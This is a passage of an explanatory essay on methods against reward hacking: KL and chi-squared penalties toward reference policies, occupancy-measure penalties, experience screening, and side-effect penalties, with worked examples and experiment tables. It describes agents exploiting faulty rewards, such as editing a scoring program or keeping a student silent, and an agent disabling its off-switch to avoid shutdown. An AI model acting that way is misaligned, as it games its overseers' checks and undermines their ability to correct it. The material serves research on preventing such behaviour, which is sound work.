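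Suppose the people whom the coding assistant imitates would never edit a scoring program. An imitator trained on a limited number of examples can't rule out such an edit, so it gives this exploit a probability of 0.0001. The divergence of the people's policy from the imitator is only 0.0001 nats, so the imitation looks almost perfect. After training at β = 2, the assistant's divergence from the imitator is 0.043 nats, but its divergence from the people's policy is infinite because it sometimes edits the scoring program.

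Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an ideal imitator. It treats every computer program that could predict people's actions as a hypothesis, gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted people's actions well so far.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until some simple event that has never happened before, such as the first power cut. After that, it does whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
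3. Both programs fit all the past data equally well, so the second has a lower weight only because it is longer. If it needs 30 extra bits, its weight is 2⁻³⁰ times that of the first.
4. After the event, a policy that follows the second program is therefore at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, from the imitator.

This total covers the rest of the agent's life, so the average penalty per action can be tiny. The extra bits describe the reward, the event, the level of reward to aim for and a short search program. If the reward is faulty, the limit on divergence still allows the agent to exploit it fully, even if the people in the training data would never have done so.

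More data gives surprisingly little protection. It includes more of the simple events, but new ones keep happening. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

### A teacher who says nothing

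Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent regularised towards Mixtral played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the sentiment of the student's replies was, on a scale from 0 to 1. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5.

They first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight but couldn't find a good setting. A weak penalty had little effect once the agent had discovered a high-reward strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could never exceed a set divergence over the whole 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

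With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, its behaviour shifted in the same direction, but it couldn't always keep the student silent. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because after those Mixtral itself was likely to continue the silence.

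GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the teachers' behaviour and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 84.7%. It also judged the original more complex or less predictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a lasting change in behaviour.

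A policy 10 nats from its reference can rely on behaviour that the reference shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple, unwanted behaviour while incurring only a small penalty, though the behaviour in this case was rude rather than catastrophic. It doesn't test whether the best ways to earn reward are generally simple, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

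### Possible replies

One response is to set a much tighter limit for the agent's whole life. This would block the construction in the proof, but an agent allowed only a few nats of divergence over its lifetime could hardly improve on the imitator. A quantilizer that uses the same imitator has a similar problem, because its bound is a multiple of the imitator's expected cost, which may be much higher than that of the people the imitator copies.

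Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one policy into another. If the coding assistant could move ten percentage points of probability, it would get the most reward by moving all ten to the exploit. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

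Their own proposal is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models make these predictions for the coding assistant:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
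| Excellent repair | 0.0999 | 0.11995 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.04 |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the people's own policy, and it can't take an action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

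The imitator asks for help less and less often, but nobody knows how to build it efficiently. A group of separately trained networks might serve as the set of models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers the plausible possibilities. The method would also limit how far an agent could surpass people by doing things they would never have tried.

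### Closeness to a reference that already makes mistakes

Even an exact copy of the reference policy may not be good enough. Developers now train many language models with an automatic checker that gives 1 point to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. With this reward, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by the same factor.

Suppose 30% of a reference model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted by the checker, and 60% are rejected. At β = 0.5, the best policy changes these shares to 62%, 21% and 17%. Correct answers and accepted errors both roughly double, so there are still three correct answers for every accepted error.

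Moya and colleagues calculate how much training can change the probability of an accepted error. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact slope of the penalised objective, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of answers accepted at the start. The probability can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the example p is 0.4, so at β = 10 the change is at most 17 percentage points. At β = 0.5 the limit is 77 points, which gives almost no protection.

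The limit does not restrict the direction of the change, and it applies equally to correct answers. It keeps errors rare only if they are rare in the reference policy and the divergence stays small.

Still, a KL penalty can prevent some harm. Without one, every policy whose answers are all accepted earns the same reward, so the final mix of right and wrong answers depends on the course of training. In a simple case with one right and one wrong accepted answer, Moya and colleagues find that training favours whichever is already more common. In one of their simulations, correctness rose when wrong answers made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

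Pulling a policy back towards the reference can also undo progress. Moya and colleagues analyse a related penalty that holds the odds between two accepted answers at their reference value. If training has made the correct answer more likely than it was under the reference policy, this penalty makes the wrong one more common again.

### How developers use KL penalties

In an influential early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared a "real" reward function with a simpler proxy. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the two rewards were very similar on text from the original model. As optimising the proxy moved the policy further from that model, the real reward rose and then fell in a roughly quadratic curve. This result supports keeping the divergence moderate, but stopping training early can also do that. Ackermann and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a KL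 penalty may not improve performance, and add that the penalty slows training.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used KL regularisation. Practice has since become more varied. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, originally included a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of openly released models, left the penalty out for tasks with rule-based rewards.

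Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a trained reward model or a language model scores the answers. A fixed rule can also be unreliable. For example, the checker in Moya and colleagues' experiment tested only the last two digits.

Some developers keep the penalty but replace its reference from time to time with a newer version of the model. Ackermann and colleagues find that these "reference resets" improve training on human feedback, and they attribute the benefit to the flatter peaks that such training reaches. But resets remove the fixed limit on how far the policy can move. If the coding assistant trained ten times at β = 10, reaching the optimum each time and using the result as its next reference, it would end up with exactly the same policy as after a single round at β = 1, and would choose the exploit 41% of the time.

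Some algorithms limit how far each update can diverge from the policy that collected the latest data. Kwa and colleagues explain that these limits keep the algorithm's estimates reliable. The limits don't tie the policy to one that people trust, so "uses KL regularisation" can refer to two quite different safeguards.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a penalty meant to leave a model more room to learn. They accept that KL penalties can greatly reduce reward hacking, but argue that these penalties restrict the choice of individual tokens too much. Their penalty instead measures distance in the reward model's compressed representation of each reply. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that hacked the reward were extreme outliers in this representation, while normal replies stayed close to those of the original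 model. The penalty applies to unusual replies as a whole, so a model can change its wording freely if the representation stays ordinary.

All of these methods need a reference policy worth staying near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) considers tasks where developers have no such policy. Its method trains an agent on the faulty reward, shows people the agent's behaviour alongside that of a mediocre but safe reference policy, and asks which they prefer. It then learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the scores of behaviour that people reject, and repeats the process. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested. The reference policy doesn't have to be good enough to imitate, because it only serves as a comparison that makes the exploit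 easy to recognise.

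## Penalising departures in the situations an agent reaches

A penalty on action probabilities compares what two policies would do in the same situation, but one unusual action can take an agent into situations the reference policy rarely reaches. A penalty on the occupancy measure compares how often the two policies reach each situation.

### Shares of time

A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time that it spends in each state s taking each action a. With discounting, the share is

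μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, every step counts equally. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for s and a. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same under any reward function of this kind, including a true reward that nobody has written down.

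Suppose a robot's episode lasts 100 steps, and at step one it can turn into a corridor lined with glassware. The reference policy takes this turning with probability 0.01 and the trained policy with probability 0.5. All their later actions match. At the turning, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats.

The other steps add nothing, so the average is 0.016 nats per step. Yet the trained robot spends half its time in the corridor, compared with 1% for the reference.

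Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

For the two occupancy measures it comes to 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. (This weights all 100 steps equally and counts the turning itself as part of the route it leads to.)

The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 1.61 nats, the same as the total for the actions. An action penalty summed over the episode would work just as well here, and one averaged over the steps would need a weight 100 times as large. When paths rejoin, the two penalties differ by more than a constant factor. Suppose the reference passes a pillar on the left 99% of the time, the trained robot passes it on the right 99% of the time, and the routes differ for only five of the 100 steps. The KL divergence is then 4.50 nats in total for the actions, but only 0.23 for the occupancy measures.

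### Chi-squared and KL divergence

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence treat rare situations very differently. Both use the ratio of the trained policy's share of time in a situation to the reference's share. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's time, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the corridor, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9.

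The gap between KL and chi-squared divergence widens as situations get rarer. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a policy raises the chance of an enormous reward from one in a million to 1% with a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats. Its chi-squared divergence would be about 100, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage such a policy far more strongly.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

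Laidlaw and colleagues base their case for this penalty on how designers choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

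This definition allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations the reference seldom reaches, so many more proxies qualify than under Skalse and colleagues' strict test. It also covers rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy, π₀ the reference policy and J the average reward. Let σ be the standard deviation of a reward over the reference's behaviour. The theorem is

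[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ(R̃) − √[(1 − r²) × χ²(μ_π‖μ_π₀)] }.

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can measure. Everything on the right except r can be estimated. The bound applies only to policies that never enter a situation the reference never enters. The proof has four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. Call them Z and Z̃.
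2. Define the proxy's error as Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one occupancy measure to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average error under the new policy is therefore at most √[(1 − r²)χ²].
4. The average of Z̃ equals r times the average of Z plus the average error. Rearranging this gives the theorem.

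In the corridor example, √χ² is 4.92. If r is 0.8 and the trained policy raises the proxy by 4 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least (4 − 0.6 × 4.92)/0.8, or 1.31 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the bound is −0.53, so the true reward may have fallen.

Maximising the right side is the same as maximising

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ(R̃)√(1 − r²).

The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that actually maximises the bound earns at least as much true reward as the reference. But designers don't know r. Setting λ equal to σ(R̃) would be safe for every positive r, but useless, because no policy could then score higher than the reference. This follows from the inequality in step 3, which limits the proxy's rise to √χ² standard deviations. To make progress, designers have to assume that r is above some minimum.

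Even with the right λ, progress isn't certain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct worlds in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy raises the bound above zero. The theorem also requires the rewards to have finite variance. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, where the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², the variance is infinite, so the correlation is undefined.

The formula also needs the condition about unvisited situations. If the reference robot never breaks the vase, the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on everything it does, so r is 1 and the formula sets λ to zero. Without the condition, nothing would then rule out the straight route, and the new robot would drive through the vase.

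### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for almost any penalty on action divergence, there is a world where a policy raises the penalised score while lowering the true reward. Their construction relies on small changes that add up. Suppose a robot almost always starts in a safe area and can leave it only once. The true reward is higher inside the safe area, but the proxy reward is higher outside it.

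If the discount factor γ is 0.99, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving the safe area and the trained policy a 2% chance, their actions there diverge by 0.004 nats per step. The discounted share of time spent in the safe area, however, falls from about a half to about a third. With γ = 0.9999 and chances of 0.01% and 0.02%, the share falls by about the same amount, but the divergence is 0.00004 nats per step.

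In the proof, the designer fixes the penalty before the world is chosen, so a long enough horizon can always make the penalty too small. A designer who knew the horizon could increase the penalty's weight, but the larger penalty would also apply to harmless changes in action.

The distinction between action and occupancy penalties disappears for a language model that writes a single reply. For the KL penalty, this is true even if each token counts as a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the action and occupancy divergences are equal apart from a constant factor. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

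### Estimating the divergence with a second network

A program can read action probabilities directly from the policy network, but it has no formula for how often a policy reaches each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the reference's. A perfect discriminator's output d would be the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' shares of time. Their algorithm, ORPO, repeats these steps:

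1. Run both policies and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging eᵈ − 1 over the trained policy's records.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (eᵈ − 1) from each of the trained policy's rewards.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards.

With a perfect discriminator, the robot would lose about 10λ of reward for each step in the corridor and gain about 0.1λ for each step elsewhere. The penalty therefore applies to all the later steps in the corridor as well as to the turn.

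The exponential makes the method unstable, so the program limits the size of the adjustment. Training crashed without a limit. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but any limit caps the penalty in the situations that the reference almost never visits.

### Results in five test environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks with faulty proxies.

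- In traffic control, self-driving cars join a simulated motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on journey times. An agent trained on the proxy alone parks a car on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway never has to slow down.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to saving money.
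- In the language-model task, a small reward model stands in for a much larger one.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

The reference policies for the first three imitate, respectively, a model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands. "State" penalties compare only the states that the policies reach, while "state-action" penalties also compare the actions taken there.

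| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
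| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference. The state-action penalties beat both action penalties in all four tasks where the two kinds differ. State penalties were less reliable, and in the traffic task they were no better than action penalties. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward.

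Glucose control is the clearest example of how an action penalty can fail. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference each time barely departs from it at any one dose, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers tried 14 weights for the action KL penalty and seven for the action chi-squared penalty, and none beat the reference. With weak KL penalties, the agent scored around −600, about the same as with no penalty. Strong ones prevented both the exploit and the improvement. The state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward.

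That penalty needed tuning too. Only three of its seven weights beat the reference, and the largest weight gave −113.3. In theory, a very strong penalty should bring the agent back to the reference, so errors in the discriminator or in training probably caused this result.

The table reports the best weight for each penalty as judged by the true reward, which a real designer couldn't use. But in each of the four tasks with an occupancy penalty, the chi-squared version worked best with λ set to one fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. If this holds elsewhere, designers would have a reasonable starting point for choosing λ.

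For language models, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was reliability. Five of the nine chi-squared penalty weights beat the reference, and they spanned a hundredfold range. Only two KL weights did, and they were next to each other. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' replies with the reference model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the reward.

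### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and a good new strategy can be as unfamiliar as an exploit. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this prevents the penalty from working. For each of four gridworlds, they trained a cautious policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the faulty reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. The cautious policy stopped learning after its training in the exploit-free version.

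They then asked whether any positive λ makes proxy return minus λ times the distance from the cautious policy highest for the desired policy. Write J for proxy return and D for distance, with the letters C, G and H for the cautious, desired (good) and hacking policies. The desired policy beats the cautious one only if

λ < (J_G − J_C)/D_G.

If the hacking policy earns more and lies further away, the desired policy beats it only if

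λ > (J_H − J_G)/(D_H − D_G).

Suppose the cautious policy scores 5 points, the desired one 8 and the hacking one 20, and the desired policy is at a distance of 2. If the hacking policy is also at a distance of 2, the penalty lowers both scores equally and can't change their order. If the hacking policy is at a distance of 6, λ has to be below 1.5 for the desired policy to beat the cautious one, but above 3 for it to beat the hacking one. A suitable λ exists only when the hacking policy is more than 10 units away; at 12, anything between 1.2 and 1.5 works. An exploit that scores higher therefore has to be more unfamiliar for a penalty to remove it and leave the improvement.

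In the Box Moving world, for instance, the agent should push a box upwards by stepping on arrows, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points. The agent can exploit this by repeatedly pushing the box down onto that cell. The best legitimate strategy is to alternate between two up-arrows. A cautious policy that rarely does either would differ greatly from both strategies.

The networks in this test estimate the value of each action, so the researchers had to turn these estimates into policies with some randomness. One method, softmax, gives better-rated actions higher probabilities. The other takes the best-rated action 95% of the time and a random action the other 5%. The table shows the share of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed.

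| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable λ existed in only 26% of these cases, and it could differ between runs. None existed in Rocks and Diamonds, where flipping a switch raises the apparent reward for a rock from −1 to 10 while a diamond still gives 1. The penalty did best in Absent Supervisor, where the exploit may gain the agent little because it is only a shortcut through a forbidden cell when nobody is watching.

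The test may understate how well the penalty would work in actual training, because it compares only three finished policies. A penalised agent could settle on a fourth that improves on the cautious policy without hacking. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers added randomness. They still show that the penalty may prevent an agent from reaching the best honest policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a correctly penalised agent won't do worse than its reference.

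### The quality of the reference policy

The reference policy may explain much of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. In the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. It already watered tomatoes well, so a policy could improve on it without departing far from it.

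Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used weaker references in three of the same tasks. Their glucose and traffic references imitated only a handful of demonstrations, and their tomato reference had learned to water only some of the plants. They used the true reward to pick the best occupancy penalty and weight for each task. Their method of repairing the reward with people's preferences still did better than this penalty. They argue that with a reference this weak, no penalty weight is likely to give near-optimal behaviour, so the reward has to change.

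The comparison somewhat favours their method, because that method also received between 361 and 6,241 simulated preferences in each round, while the penalty received no new information about what people wanted.

### Screening experiences instead of policies

Opryshko and colleagues propose MCVL, a method with no distance penalty. The agent keeps its own estimates of reward and future value, which it first learns from experiences free of exploits. When the reward in a new experience differs from the agent's estimate, the program briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

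In Rocks and Diamonds, a copy that learns from the 10-point rock starts pushing rocks. Rocks are still a loss under the current estimates, so this copy scores lower and the program discards the experience. If the agent learns a quicker way to the diamonds from an experience, the score rises and the program keeps that experience. The method can therefore accept large changes in behaviour if they serve what the agent already values.

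MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three tasks with simulated bodies, where training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. Much of this success may come from the clean data at the start. Freezing the reward estimate after the first stage matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, although it failed badly where the estimate contained errors. In Box Moving, an agent that skipped the first stage hacked as much as an ordinary one, but a first stage of 300 steps prevented hacking in every run.

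In the gridworlds, the clean data came from versions with the exploit removed, so someone had to know what the exploit was. For the simulated bodies, random movements were enough because they seldom triggered the exploit. Tomato Watering also needed a model of the world that was unaffected by the false appearance of watered plants.

The method can't detect a fault that the agent's first estimates already contain. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collects bonus points instead of finishing the course. If the agent has learned that bonuses are valuable, collecting more will pass the check. A robot whose reward has never accounted for the vase would also pass the check while breaking the vase.

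## Penalising side effects and changes in what can be achieved

An occupancy penalty needs a reference policy, and for many jobs nobody has one worth trusting. An impact penalty compares the agent with a baseline instead, such as the course that events would have taken if the agent had done nothing. At each step the agent earns

reward − λ × deviation from the baseline.

Designers therefore have to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation and a penalty weight, and a bad choice of any of them can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

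### The world without the AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. They subtract a penalty for impact from its score instead of listing everything it must not do. The score for paperclips has an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, while the penalty has no limit. Making an enormous number of paperclips therefore can't make up for an enormous impact.

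The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so this world is a real possibility. The penalty compares what is likely to happen if the signal gets through with what is likely if it doesn't.

Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore most details. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of readings. An AI that already controlled the world could set the readings to any values, so the penalty is meant to deter the early steps towards control.

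They compare probabilities because trivial acts can have large consequences. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this decides a close election. If each candidate had a 50% chance with either breakfast, the AI's choice has no effect on the probabilities. An AI that rigged the election would raise one candidate's chance from 50% to 100%.

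Nobody has built such a penalty, and choosing the measurements would be a huge task. Later researchers made the problem manageable by working in small simulated worlds with an explicit "do nothing" action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still describes low impact as hard to formalise.

### Three baselines and their side effects

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure and tests each in gridworlds.

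The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Suppose a robot has to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. The robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, so it has a reason to stop other people from changing things, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

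The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot no longer gains by taking it. But suppose the robot's job is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With 17 steps left and a penalty of 1 point per step, the robot loses 17 points if it keeps the vase safe, but only 3 if it puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later. The robot collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then undoes the rescue, which is called offsetting.

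The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing for the latest step only. After the rescue, an intact vase is part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

This baseline can miss delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, the baseline already includes the fall. The program can correct this by simulating two futures, one that starts with the robot's action and one that starts with a step of waiting. The robot does nothing after that first step in either future, and the vase breaks only in the one that starts with the robot's action.

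A harder problem is that doing nothing may be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent did nothing for a moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent is not penalised for spilling the coffee while driving.

### One vase or a hundred

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. If getting from one state to another takes at least n steps, the reachability of the second state from the first is γⁿ. If there is no way to get there, the reachability is 0. The unreachability penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state.

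This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase can break 99 more without increasing the penalty. The deviation measure causes this problem, so changing the baseline doesn't fix it.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, considers every state that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

relative reachability penalty = average over all states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0).

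Suppose a room has three vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else that matters. There are eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are intact. With γ = 1, so that only permanent losses count, the penalties are:

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

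Each further breakage now adds to the penalty, but by less than the one before. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last one would add only about 0.001. The increases shrink because the formula gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

If γ is below 1, reversible changes are penalised too. With γ = 0.99 and a repair that takes ten steps, the reachability of an intact vase falls from 1 to 0.90.

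The experiments used three small worlds: the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt, and a room where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. Scores are averages over 20 runs, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99.

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
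|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.80 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In the first two worlds, a badly chosen baseline made a fairly well-behaved agent cause harm. The unreachability penalty scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, because pushing the box in any direction made the starting state unreachable.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers used the true score to choose the best of eight penalty weights for each case, and the program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. It also tracked how reachable every state was from every other, which is impossible in a large world.

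### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by what the agent could still achieve. They note that designers correct a reward when they see it going wrong, but that a correction is no use if the agent has already destroyed something the right goal requires. Although nobody knows the right goal in advance, damage that rules it out will often rule out other goals too. An agent that stays able to pursue a variety of goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one.

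Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to carry out. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could obtain by taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i alone. The formulas are

change = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

new reward = task reward − λ × change / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait).

Dividing by the total makes the scale of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, so multiplying them all by ten would not change the fraction.

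In this example, the robot has three auxiliary goals, and the second requires the vase. Each route counts as a single action, and the robot gets 1 point from the task for the direct route and 0.9 for the detour.

| Choice | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Change | Change / 15 | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route, breaking the vase | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.533 | 1 |
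| Detour | 4.8 | 7.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.9 |

The direct route is worth 1 − 0.533λ and the detour 0.9 − 0.027λ, so the detour is worth more once λ exceeds about 0.2. The robot stops working only when λ exceeds about 34, so the designer has plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, but this method also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because people must be able to switch the agent off to correct it. An agent that expects to be switched off could increase its power to achieve almost any goal by hiding in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

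The simple formula can still miss an attempt to avoid shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. Disabling it at once gives an attainable value of 250. Waiting gives 249, because the value is calculated as if the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal and disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1. If the calculation instead has the agent do nothing after its first action, waiting leads to shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch is much larger.

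### Which parts of the method matter

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
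|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
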